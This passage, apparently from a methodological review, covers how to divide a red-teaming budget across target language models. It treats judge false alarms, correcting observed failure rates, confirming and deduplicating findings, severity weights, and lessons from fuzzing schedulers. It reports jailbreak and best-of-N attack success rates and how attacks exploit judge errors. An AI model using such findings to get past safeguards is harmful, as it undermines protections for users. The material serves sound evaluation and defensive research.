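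The harshest assessment comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from attacks on four open-weight models. An automatic judge had flagged every output as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) that way. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. One judge's accuracy on plain requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

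Those accuracy figures don't describe judges in ordinary use, because the first judge had removed the outputs it considered safe and the other four never saw the plain refusals that make up most of a campaign. All four also date from 2024, and current models may do better. A bigger worry for a red team is that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a behaviour and were consistently wrong about it. A panel of judges, such as the one Franco used to confirm jailbreaks, protects against one judge's mistakes but not against mistakes the judges share.

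Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, reports a more encouraging result with three newer models as judges. The judges agreed unanimously on all four jailbreaks, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a refusal was firm or soft, which doesn't affect a count of failures. However, the experiment included only 15 conversations and had no human labels to check the verdicts against.

### How false alarms misdirect a scheduler

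A scheduler can tolerate some kinds of judge error. If the judge misses a quarter of the failures on every target but never raises a false alarm, each observed rate is three quarters of the true one and the order of the targets stays the same. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that its judge, which missed many cases but wrongly flagged at most 1.5%, made the reported rates too low but left comparisons between groups roughly right.

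False alarms do more damage when failures are rare, because nearly every output is then an opportunity for one. The observed failure rate is

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge might catch 90% of failures on each of two targets. The first target fails 0.5% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its harmless outputs, perhaps because the model discusses dangerous topics at length before declining. The second fails 2% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless outputs. The first therefore appears to fail 5.4% of the time and the second 2.8%. A scheduler using these apparent rates would give more of the budget to the first target, although the second fails four times as often.

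More attempts will only reinforce the scheduler's incorrect ranking. After 1,000 attempts on each target, the first has about 54 flags, of which four or five are real, and the second has about 28, of which 18 are real. In fuzzing terms, the first target is like a program that repeatedly sets off the crash detector without crashing.

A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 on the first system, but 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. They recommend that red teams measure and report a judge's performance separately for each target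 system and each attack method.

Attacks can also exploit judge errors. An attack that generates many responses and keeps any that the judge flags will collect false alarms along with real failures. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, such an attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. A scheduler that uses the judge's flags to choose targets also selects for false alarms along with real failures, but across the whole campaign.

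### Correcting the observed rate

If the team knows the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, it can reverse the calculation:

true rate ≈ (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to the failure rates of language models. For the first target above, the correction gives (5.425 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 0.5%. For the second, it gives (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2%, which puts the two targets back in the right order.

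The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled outputs, which weakens the correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from those labels. Their formula shows that when failures are rare, uncertainty about the judge's recall hardly matters, but uncertainty about its false-alarm rate can be larger than the estimate itself.

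Suppose the team measured the 5% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless outputs. The corrected estimate of 0.5% then has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, even with unlimited attempts on the target. Reducing that error to 0.25 points would take about 10,400 labelled outputs. When failures are rare, labels should therefore go mainly to harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest using a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

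The same difficulty arises when a team only wants to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the rate the judge would report for a target exactly at that limit. If the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a limit of 1% becomes a reported rate of 5.85%. The judge would report 5% for a target that never fails, so the team has to detect a difference of less than one percentage point.

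If the judge flags nothing on a target, there is nothing to correct. Zhang and colleagues note that the team can't infer the true rate from an observed rate of zero, however well it knows the judge's recall. The correction can also give a negative failure rate when the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) identifies two conditions under which corrected rates are unreliable. One is a small gap between recall and false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by that gap and so magnifies any error in the numerator. The general-purpose judge in RedTWIZ has a gap of about 0.15, which multiplies errors by nearly seven, while the chosen judge has a gap of 0.61, which multiplies them by 1.6.

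The other condition is a judge that performs differently on different models. Fiedler shows that measuring the judge once and applying the same correction to every model can reverse a comparison. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a gap of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, and a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was the better one. Measuring the judge separately on every target avoids this but requires many labels. For the 200 targets in the earlier example, 200 labels each would come to 40,000, four times the number of attempts in the budget.

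### Confirming findings before counting them

A cheaper method is to have the judge flag outputs and have people check only the flags. In the example with two misordered targets, 2,000 attempts produce about 82 flags. Reviewing them confirms four or five failures in the first target and 18 in the second, so the second ranks higher, and no one has to estimate a false-alarm rate. The scheduler should then use only confirmed findings. This matters most under a rule that stops funding a target after any report, because a single false alarm would end the search of that target.

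Reviewers' reports also need checking. In a later batch, Zhang and colleagues had one reviewer look for problems in each type of conversation and a second try to refute every report. Of 147 suspected issues, the second review confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22. If the scheduler had been rewarded for every suspected issue, more than two fifths of its reward would have come from unconfirmed ones.

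Teams should also confirm patterns, such as a model failing more often on a certain type of request. With enough types to choose from, some will look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested for this by shuffling the errors in a dataset so that no real pattern remained, and repeating the search 50,000 times. In its larger configuration, the method reported at least one pattern in 9.8% of searches, but in only 3.7% after a check on held-back data. However, with small samples, the check rarely confirmed a real pattern when error rates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

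Reviewing several flags per behaviour gives some protection against poor judges. The counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that each flag has a 22% chance of being real. If flags were independent, ten of them would give a 91% chance of at least one real failure. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge that misreads one answer will often misread similar ones.

Checking flagged outputs doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. To find those, people need to read an audit sample, which is a random selection of unflagged outputs. A small sample is enough to expose a judge that misses a whole kind of failure. If a fifth of the unflagged outputs are failures, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. Occasional misses are much harder to detect. By the rule of three, a team that reads 300 unflagged outputs and finds no failures can conclude only, with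 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 100 unflagged outputs are failures.

The audit should cover every target, including those where the judge has flagged nothing. Otherwise a target whose outputs the judge can't read will look safe, lose its share of the budget and produce even fewer outputs that might reveal the mistake.

### When two findings are the same

Counting findings is difficult in fuzzing too, because a single bug can cause many crashes. Manès and colleagues describe the ideal result of deduplication as a set of test cases that each trigger a different bug, but the usual methods fall well short of this.

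Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how far the number of crashing inputs can exceed the number of bugs. They took 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of a small program called cxxfilt and ran them on 812 later versions. If the same fix stopped two inputs from crashing the program, they counted the two as one bug. Nine bugs caused nearly all of the crashes.

A common method, which treats crashes as different if they reach different code, would have reported 57,044 unique crashes. Another, which groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, would have reported 595. The second method also made the opposite mistake of combining separate bugs. About 16% of its groups contained more than one bug, so a tester who kept one crash from each group could have thrown real bugs away.

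Such errors can mislead a scheduler. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and another for only two, and the number of crashes in a run was at best weakly related to the number of bugs. One of the two fuzzers that Klees and colleagues compared produced far more "unique" crashes than the other but found only slightly more bugs, so a scheduler that used those crashes as its reward would have strongly preferred a fuzzer that was barely better. Later methods such as *FuzzerAid* (2022) are meant to group crashes by root cause.

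Red teams are therefore not alone in having a problem with duplicates, but they lack the test that Klees and colleagues used. A fix to a program often changes a few lines, whereas retraining a model changes its responses to many requests at once. Two failures that disappear after retraining may not have had a common cause.

A red team has to write its own rule instead. It might count two failures as one if they break the same policy on the same target through the same kind of framing. Klees and colleagues say that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective even for software. A broader or narrower rule will change the number of findings, but this does less harm if the team chooses the rule before testing begins and applies it to every target.

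Language models can help with the sorting. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones. At that rate of false matches, the model would wrongly match about 158 of the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 distinct findings. If the errors fell at random and the team merged all findings linked by a chain of matches, about 95 of the 100 would end up in a single group. It is safer to compare each new finding with one clear example from each existing group and have a person approve any merge.

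### Weighing findings by severity

Confirmed and deduplicated findings still differ in importance. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, tested nine models on 989 requests about misconduct such as fraud and money laundering. Three judge models rated the severity of each harmful answer as low, medium or high, weighted 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The score also gives credit for safe alternatives, makes a small allowance for disclaimers and subtracts points when the judges disagree.

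After up to five rounds of attack, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B had given harmful answers to 95.9% of the requests and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 80.1%. Yet on the score, where higher is safer, Nemotron did slightly better, at −0.266 against −0.271. A scheduler based on success rates would direct more attacks at Nemotron, while one based on the score would treat the two models almost the same. Because the score combines several things, it doesn't show whether Nemotron's failures were milder or its points came from something else.

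The choice of severity weights can change which target ranks first. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the security of AI-written code, gives medium problems a weight of 1, high ones 2 and critical ones 4. A high-severity finding is worth twice as much as a medium one on this scale, but only one and a half times as much on the finance scale that Dimino and colleagues use. Suppose one target yields eight medium findings per 100 attempts and another yields five high ones. The first target scores higher on the finance scale (5.3 to 5), but the second scores higher on the code scale (10 to 8).

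Both scales are also fairly flat. The most severe finding counts three times as much as the least severe on one scale and four times as much on the other. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury weight irreversible actions five times as heavily as read-only requests. None of these ratios reaches the factor of ten that would move the strong target ahead of the middling one in the example with 300 attempts. A team that considers one rare failure worse than dozens of minor ones needs steeper weights, or a separate budget for the targets where such a failure could occur.

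*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* includes both weighted and unweighted scores, so readers can see how much the weights matter. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends separate figures for compliance, severity, cost and sensitivity to the test settings. A scheduler still needs a single number to rank targets, but a team that records the components separately can later check whether different weights would have changed how it divided its effort among targets.

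## Checking whether early progress predicts later findings

Boian's gains were in coverage, and they matter to someone looking for bugs only if early coverage predicts later findings. Liu and Tong tested that assumption in *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing*. Like a red team, they had many targets, one shared budget and a goal that differed from the progress signal.

### Replaying recorded campaigns

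Liu and Tong used two public collections of smart contracts, which are small programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. SmartBugs has 143 contracts with known flaws. SolidiFI has 350, made by inserting flaws of seven types into 50 ordinary contracts. A report counted as correct if it named the right type of flaw. The goal was to get a correct report on as many contracts as possible, so a second correct report on the same contract added nothing.

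They measured the budget in executions, each of which runs one transaction. Like Woo and colleagues, they compared schedulers by replaying logs. They ran each contract on its own to record these logs, with eight runs of up to 6,000 executions for each SmartBugs contract and four runs of up to 4,000 for each SolidiFI contract. Each turn in the replay gave a contract the next five executions from its log.

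Replay is valid here because nothing outside a contract's campaign affects it. After 1,500 executions, the campaign is in the same state whether they ran all at once or in pieces. Liu and Tong checked this by running 1,500 executions as one block, as 30 blocks of 50 and as four uneven blocks, and the logs were identical.

The logs also show the best possible allocation in hindsight. If a contract's first correct report came at execution 27, stopping sooner yields no correct report, and any execution after the 27th is wasted. The best plan is therefore to start with the contracts that need the fewest executions and give each exactly what it needs until the budget runs out. With 100 executions and four contracts that need 5, 20, 60 and 300, this plan gets correct reports on three contracts, while giving each contract 25 executions gets them on two.

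The effort needed varied far more than that in the real collections. Among the SmartBugs campaigns that produced a correct report, half did so within 27 executions, but one in twenty needed more than 1,939. Of all campaigns, 46% produced no correct report before the recording ended.

### More coverage without more findings

At an average of 100 executions per contract, uniform allocation got correct reports on 53.2 of the 143 SmartBugs contracts, averaged over the eight recordings. The best possible allocation would have reached 73.8, about 20 more. None of the eight schedulers that used feedback during the campaign did better than uniform allocation. The table shows five of these schedulers.

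| Allocation | 20 executions per contract | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible in hindsight | 62.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Uniform | 35.2 | 53.2 | 64.8 |
| EXP3 | 34.1 | 53.1 | 64.8 |
| UCB1 | 32.9 | 52.9 | 64.5 |
| Missing mass | 34.0 | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| Stop after any report | 34.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Discovery-rate greedy | 33.2 | 43.5 | 46.8 |

The discovery-rate greedy scheduler always gives budget to the contract that has recently revealed the most new code per execution. UCB1 and EXP3, two standard bandit methods, also favor contracts that reveal new code, but they keep returning to neglected ones, UCB1 through a bonus for rarely tried contracts and EXP3 through random choice. These returns probably explain why both methods stayed so close to uniform allocation.

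UCB1 increased code coverage, as its designers intended. At 100 executions per contract, it covered 14.4% more code than uniform allocation but produced correct reports on slightly fewer contracts.

Over the whole range of budgets, the best feedback scheduler on SmartBugs was EXP3, at 1.7% below uniform allocation. Liu and Tong also made 144 comparisons with uniform allocation at individual budgets, of which 91 significantly favoured uniform and two significantly favoured the alternative. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each direction. Changing the slice size made little difference to these results, as did rescoring the logs as if the flaw detectors had fired up to eight times earlier. The overall test could detect only differences of about 2% or more, so feedback scheduling may still have a smaller benefit.

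The study used one fuzzer, and most of the contracts were small and written in old versions of their programming language. The typical campaign reached 95% of its eventual coverage within 200 executions, so a coverage signal had little time to be useful. Feedback has helped find bugs elsewhere. CAROL, for instance, found more bugs than earlier schedulers when dividing 24-hour campaigns between fuzzers.

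Adaptive allocation also did much better in the airline trials that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed. With 50 trials to spend, their main scheduler found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a perfect one could have found, against 25% for uniform allocation. But they counted repeated failures, so a scheduler could do well by returning to scenarios that had already failed. Liu and Tong's schedulers had a harder task. Each contract counts only once toward the total, so a scheduler has to predict which contracts will yield a first correct report.

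### Why unexplored code was a poor guide

One of the failed schedulers used an idea from ecology. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares testing a program to surveying insects in a rain forest. If many species turn up only once in a biologist's sample, the biologist has probably missed many more. In Böhme's version, each test input is an insect, and its species might be the path the input takes through the program.

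The missing mass is the probability that the next input will belong to a species nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs so far.

Böhme fuzzed an image library for 12 hours, generating 63.6 million inputs, and found 447 paths that only one input had taken. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million estimates the chance that the next input takes a new path, which is about seven in a million, or one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours there were 95 such paths among 124.8 million inputs, or one new path per 1.3 million. The time since the last discovery fell from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which would have suggested that new paths were becoming more common, although they had become about nine times rarer.

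Böhme hoped that estimates like this would help divide time between programs. He called OSS-Fuzz's equal budgets "a waste of resources" because some campaigns stop making progress within hours while others keep making it for days. That argument works if the aim is to explore programs. But Liu and Tong's missing-mass scheduler, which combined the estimate with the number of reports per newly reached piece of code, did worse than equal shares at getting correct reports.

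To find out why, they tested the signals themselves. After 100 executions, they took the contracts that had no correct report yet and checked whether each signal ranked the contracts about to produce one above the rest. They scored each ranking by AUC, which is the chance that a random contract about to produce a correct report has a higher signal than a random one that isn't. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

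| Signal after 100 executions | AUC, report within 50 more | AUC, report within 200 more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Missing mass, flaw-related events only | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| New code in the last 25 executions | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Total code covered | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reports of any type so far | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Missing mass measures how much unseen behaviour is left, and most of a program's behaviour is harmless. Contracts with a higher missing mass tended to need more executions before their first correct report, probably because such contracts are more complicated and the fuzzer takes longer to reach the flaw. Counting only events related to flaws, such as payments and calls to other contracts, made the signal worse.

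Liu and Tong also tried giving more executions to contracts with less missing mass, as an AUC of 0.32 might suggest, but got correct reports on only 26.5 contracts, half as many as with equal allocation. The individual AUCs are noisy. Under equal allocation, doubling the budget from 100 to 200 executions per contract adds correct reports on only six contracts, so each AUC depends on a handful of reports per recording. None of the ten AUCs exceeds 0.51, which is stronger evidence than any single value.

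Red teams could also estimate missing mass by sorting a model's responses into kinds and counting the kinds seen only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to the situations a machine-learning system encounters in use, including those with too few examples as well as those with none. But an estimate covers only what the testing method could have produced, as Böhme points out for fuzzers. A low missing mass on single English prompts is therefore no evidence about long conversations or other languages.

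The estimate also assumes that samples are independent draws from a fixed population. Lee and Böhme (2025) explain in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that it runs slightly high on average even when this assumption holds, although the error shrinks as the sample grows. An attacker who builds each prompt on the last one violates the assumption, as do fuzzers that reuse promising inputs. Böhme found that his estimates for such fuzzers still improved with more inputs, but he had millions of them and a red team may have a few hundred.

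### What a false alarm does to a stopping rule

Another failed scheduler divided the budget among contracts that had not yet produced a report. This rule looks right because each contract counted only once. In the earlier example of three targets and 300 attempts, dropping each target after its first failure roughly doubled the chance of finding a failure in the strong target.

That example assumed a perfect judge. Liu and Tong's scheduler could not distinguish a correct report from one naming the wrong type of flaw, and it stopped testing a contract after either kind. It reached 45.6 contracts at 100 executions per contract and only 47.4 at 400, while uniform allocation rose from 53.2 to 64.8. The larger budget helped the scheduler little because it had already stopped testing many contracts whose flaws the fuzzer could still have found.

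A judge's false alarms would do the same to a red team. For the target from the last section that fails 0.5% of the time, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs would raise its first flag after about 18 attempts on average, and that flag would be false 11 times out of 12. Catching the first real failure would take about 222 attempts on average. A team that stops at the first flag would therefore usually abandon this target long before finding a real failure, and unless someone checked the flag, the team would also record a weakness it hadn't found.

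Human confirmation solves this problem too. The team can pause a flagged target until someone has checked the output, which wastes little time when there are plenty of other targets to test.

### Knowing the order and knowing the cost

Liu and Tong next tested what information would have helped a scheduler. They gave simulated schedulers facts that no real scheduler could have and measured how far each fact closed the gap between uniform allocation and the best possible allocation.

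One set of schedulers used the exact order of the contracts from easiest to hardest. Each divided the budget by rank in one of three ways, such as giving equal shares to the top contracts and nothing to the others. Another scheduler used an estimate of how many executions each contract needed. It allocated budget first to the contracts with the lowest estimates, with some margin for error.

| What the scheduler knew | Share of the gap recovered at 100 executions per contract |
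|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, best way of dividing | 29% |
| Good ranking (AUC about 0.9) | 10% |
| Exact costs | 100% |
| Costs with small errors (σ = 0.25) | 78% |
| Costs with moderate errors (σ = 0.5) | 61% |
| Costs with large errors (σ = 1) | 25% |

If the errors are on a logarithmic scale, as seems likely for costs that vary a thousandfold, a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and about 2.7 at σ = 1. So fairly rough cost estimates work better than a perfect ranking, but very rough ones don't, and at σ = 2 they did worse than equal shares.

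Ranking targets by difficulty doesn't show how many attempts each one needs. Suppose a team has 1,000 attempts for targets A, B and C, and knows that A is the easiest and C the hardest. It might give them 545, 273 and 182 attempts, in proportion to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If the targets need 10, 40 and 900 attempts, this plan succeeds on A and B, although the budget was enough for all three. If they need 300, 600 and 900, it succeeds only on A, although the budget was enough for A and B. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the best allocation is different. A ranking also doesn't show where to stop, because it puts the hopeless targets last without showing where they begin.

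Real schedulers have to estimate how many executions each target needs, and Liu and Tong built one that does so from past campaigns. It predicts each contract's chance of a correct report by each of 16 budget levels, using features of the code that can be read without running it. Every contract first gets 15% of an equal share. The allocator then gives more executions to whichever contract has the largest predicted gain per execution. If 60 more executions would raise one contract's chance by 0.3 and 10 more would raise another's by 0.1, the second comes first, since it gains 0.01 per execution against 0.005. While predicted gains remain, the allocator applies a soft cap of three times an equal share to each contract. It then divides any leftover budget equally.

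On fresh recordings, this allocator beat uniform allocation by 5.38% on SmartBugs and 4.81% on SolidiFI, averaged over a range of budgets. These gains are reliable but small compared with the best allocation's gain, which was 39% more SmartBugs contracts reached than under uniform allocation at 100 executions per contract. On three other collections, with 8, 55 and 99 contracts, the allocator's gains ranged from 1.99% to 6.54%. A version with separate settings for each budget did worse than uniform allocation on the smallest collection, which suggests that fine-tuning such a rule is risky.

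The fresh recordings covered the same contracts, so they show that the gain is repeatable but not how large it would be on new contracts. Liu and Tong left each contract's own results out of the training data used to make its prediction. For SolidiFI, though, that data could still include the six other variants of the same original contract. The three extra collections are a better test of new contracts because Liu and Tong never trained the allocator on them, but they did look at earlier results from these collections while tuning it.

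The largest improvement over equal executions came from giving each contract the same computing time. This produced correct reports on 67.2 contracts, 19% more than the 56.5 from equal executions with the same total computing budget. The best of the four adaptive schedulers that Liu and Tong tested on this basis fell 13.8% short of equal time. They measured the trained allocator's gains only in executions, so it may or may not beat equal time.

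Red-teaming attempts also vary widely in how much money and expert time they use, so a team should decide which of the two limits its work, and measure its budget in that unit, before comparing any scheduler with equal allocation.

### Estimating the cost of a finding in an AI system

Some rankings of AI models take very little computing to produce. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 small open models with six methods, using up to 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They then sent each model the same requests directly. The two approaches ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across model families, although the full attack took about 29 minutes of computing per request and the direct question took about a second.

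But the direct questions succeeded less than 5% of the time on nearly all models except the weakest. Their results were good at predicting which of two models would resist attacks longer, but not how much longer. Liu and Tong's evidence suggests that even a perfect ranking of this kind would give a scheduler less than a third of the possible gain.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate something closer to cost. They make the same number of attempts, n, at each harmful request and then predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts:

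share after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n / N)^α

The exponent α depends on how unevenly successes are spread across requests. If many requests almost never succeed, α is small and extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. In tests on two older models, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 gave an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

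The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of attempts needed to succeed on a given share of requests. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 to succeed on 95% of requests, and it needed 484. Their two other predictions were off by 12% and 19%. These estimates are good by the standards of Liu and Tong's simulations, but they extrapolate only a short way beyond the data.

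Longer forecasts are much more fragile. Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each. Reaching 95% would take about 18,100 attempts per request if α = 0.4, but 6,400 if α = 0.5. This small error in α changes the number of attempts needed almost threefold, and an error of about that size left Liu and Tong's simulated scheduler with a quarter of the gap. Feng and colleagues also found larger errors when some requests had received more attempts than others. An adaptive campaign therefore tends to produce worse data for planning the next one than an equal-allocation campaign of the same size.

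Some targets produce no failures during a pilot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this problem by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a particular harmful output, even if that output never appears. They then extend the trend in the sample's ten highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts.

They used these forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write the attack prompts under a fixed budget. The forecasts were right about which model was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two models' results differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They are therefore useful for avoiding large mistakes, but many closer decisions would be little better than guesses.

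A team can also start from past campaigns, as Liu and Tong's allocator does, but AI systems change faster than old contracts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ordered 30 known attacks by their past success rates. At least one of the first five worked on 77% of harmful requests to GPT-5.2, but on only 19% after the researchers added a filter for harmful content. The filter itself explains part of that drop, since even the best scheduler they tried reached only 35% with it in place. The gap between 19% and 35% shows roughly how much the outdated order reduced success. Records from before a change of model or safeguards can still suggest where to begin, but they shouldn't decide which targets get no budget.

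### Testing a signal before trusting it

A red team can run Liu and Tong's test on its own targets. It first needs to record the same attack method running on each target for longer than any budget it expects to use. The log should include every output with its judge score and cost, as well as the effort spent before the first confirmed finding. People should confirm the findings. An overall success rate can't replace the effort measure because, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, it counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole budget.

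The length of a log matters because a replay can't go past the end of the log. When Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed budgets of 700 trials from a collection of 824, all four of their adaptive strategies found over 99% of the possible failures because the budget covered most of the collection.

Recording 30 targets at 500 attempts each takes 15,000 attempts, more than the whole budget in the earlier example with 200 targets. The check makes sense for a team that tests similar systems every few months, or one that already has complete logs from an equal-effort campaign.

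The team then cuts each log into slices of, say, 25 attempts and works out its candidate signals at the end of each slice, using only what had happened by then. Three signals seem worth trying:

- **New kinds of response.** The team sorts responses into kinds and calculates f₁ / n. It should try this with and without refusals, because a model that refuses in many different ways will have a high missing mass and may never fail.
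- **Rising judge scores.** If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the team can compare the average over the latest slice with the one before.
- **Weakening refusals.** This is the share of recent replies that partly comply or start to explain, where earlier replies refused outright.

For each signal, the team checks whether targets with high values were more likely to produce a new confirmed finding in the next 100 attempts. Human reviewers must confirm the findings. If both the signal and the outcome come from the judge's scores, a target whose harmless answers the judge tends to overrate will score high on both, and the signal will seem to predict failures that never happened.

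The test also needs enough findings. If only 3 of 30 targets produce a finding in the next 100 attempts, a signal with no predictive value will have an AUC outside the range 0.32 to 0.68 about a third of the time. Combining results from several points in each log helps, but less than adding the same number of separate targets would.

The team can build schedulers from the signals that pass and replay the logs to compare them with equal shares at several budgets. It should also calculate the best possible allocation from the logs. If equal shares achieve 95% of that allocation's result, there is little reason to build anything more complicated. Otherwise, the team should choose a scheduler using some of the targets and test it on the rest, because when it tries many schedulers, a few will look good by luck.

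### When lessons carry over between targets

Replay assumes that an attempt would have had the same result whenever the team made it. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury make a similar assumption about the order of their trials, which is reasonable because each trial starts the task afresh. In red teaming, however, later attempts often build on earlier ones. A person who finds a weakness in one model will try it on the next, and some automated attackers store prompts that worked.

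Suppose a team records targets A and B separately, and the first finding comes at attempt 80 on A and attempt 400 on B. In a live campaign, the prompt that broke A might break B on the first try, so the two findings would take 81 attempts. The replay would count 480 attempts and undervalue any scheduler that tests A first.

The error can also go the other way. If the team recorded B after A and reused the prompt it had found on A, the log would show B failing on the first attempt. A replayed scheduler that started with B would then get credit for an immediate finding, although it would not yet have had the prompt.

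A scheduler can adapt during a replay as long as the attacks stay fixed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* used a fixed set of attacks, so a team with a complete log of their results could replay the requests in any order. The order still affected which attacks the scheduler chose. Across five orderings of the same requests, one adaptive scheduler's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and its defences. A team should therefore replay each scheduler in several orders and check how much the results vary.

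To make recordings suitable for replay, the team can clear the attacker's memory between targets and use the same starting prompts for each. The results then apply only to campaigns run the same way. If sharing prompts between targets is important to the team's method, the team can treat closely related targets as one, or compare schedulers in live campaigns with separate attackers and equal budgets. Live comparisons require far more attempts because each scheduler needs its own, but they include the benefit of what the team learns during the campaign.

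## Discovery rates that rise, stall or cross

A scheduler such as Boian gives a program less time when testing it yields little new coverage, on the assumption that the yield will stay low. In red-teaming, a target can go hours without failing and then fail repeatedly once somebody finds an attack that works. A scheduler that follows recent results would probably have stopped testing the target by then. How much this matters depends on what makes discovery rates rise and how often that happens.

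### Why returns decline when nothing changes

Suppose a target has several distinct failures, and failure i turns up with the same probability pᵢ on every attempt, whatever happened before. It is a new finding on attempt n + 1 only if it stayed hidden for the first n attempts, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and then appears, which has probability pᵢ. Adding up over all the failures gives

expected new findings on the next attempt = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

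Each term shrinks as n grows, so the sum does too. This is also true of any single campaign, since the number of undiscovered failures can only fall.

The mix of common and rare failures affects only how fast the discovery rate falls. Common failures tend to be found early, so later discoveries are mostly rarer ones. After 99 attempts, a failure with a 1% chance per attempt adds more to the expected rate than a failure with any other chance. A failure with a 10% chance has almost certainly been found by then, and one with a 0.1% chance is unlikely to appear on the next attempt.

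A rising expected rate therefore means some probability has changed. The attacker may have learned from earlier attempts or borrowed a method that worked on another target. A long conversation may have led up to a request that the model would have refused at the start. Or the developer may have updated the target.

Chance alone can also make a discovery rate appear to rise. A target that averages one new finding per block of attempts will show rising counts over three consecutive blocks, such as 0, 1 and 3, about 5% of the time. Among 200 such targets, about ten would appear to have a rising rate.

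A better check splits the attempts on a target in half and counts the findings in each half. If failures turn up independently with fixed probabilities, each finding is at least as likely to fall in the first half as in the second. The chance that 9 or more of 10 findings fall in the second half is then at most 1.1%, but the chance for 7 or more can be as high as 17%. Even the 9-of-10 threshold could produce about two false alarms among 200 targets with ten findings each.

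### Declining rates that cross

The discovery rates of two targets can cross even when both are declining. Suppose target A has 10 failures that each appear in 5% of attempts, and target B has 100 failures that each appear in 0.2%.

| Attempts on each target so far | A, expected findings on the next attempt | B, expected findings on the next attempt | A, findings so far | B, findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
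| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 10.0 | 33.0 |

B becomes the better choice after 19 attempts on each. A team that compared total findings would keep preferring A until about attempt 48, by which time the next attempt on B is expected to yield more than four times as many findings as the next attempt on A.

Adaptive allocation can still work when discovery rates cross, provided the scheduler uses recent returns. In *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016) studied bandits in which an option's reward changes each time the player chooses it. They had crowd workers in mind, who may improve with practice or lose interest. If every option's reward can only decline, the best policy is the greedy one of always choosing the option with the highest next reward.

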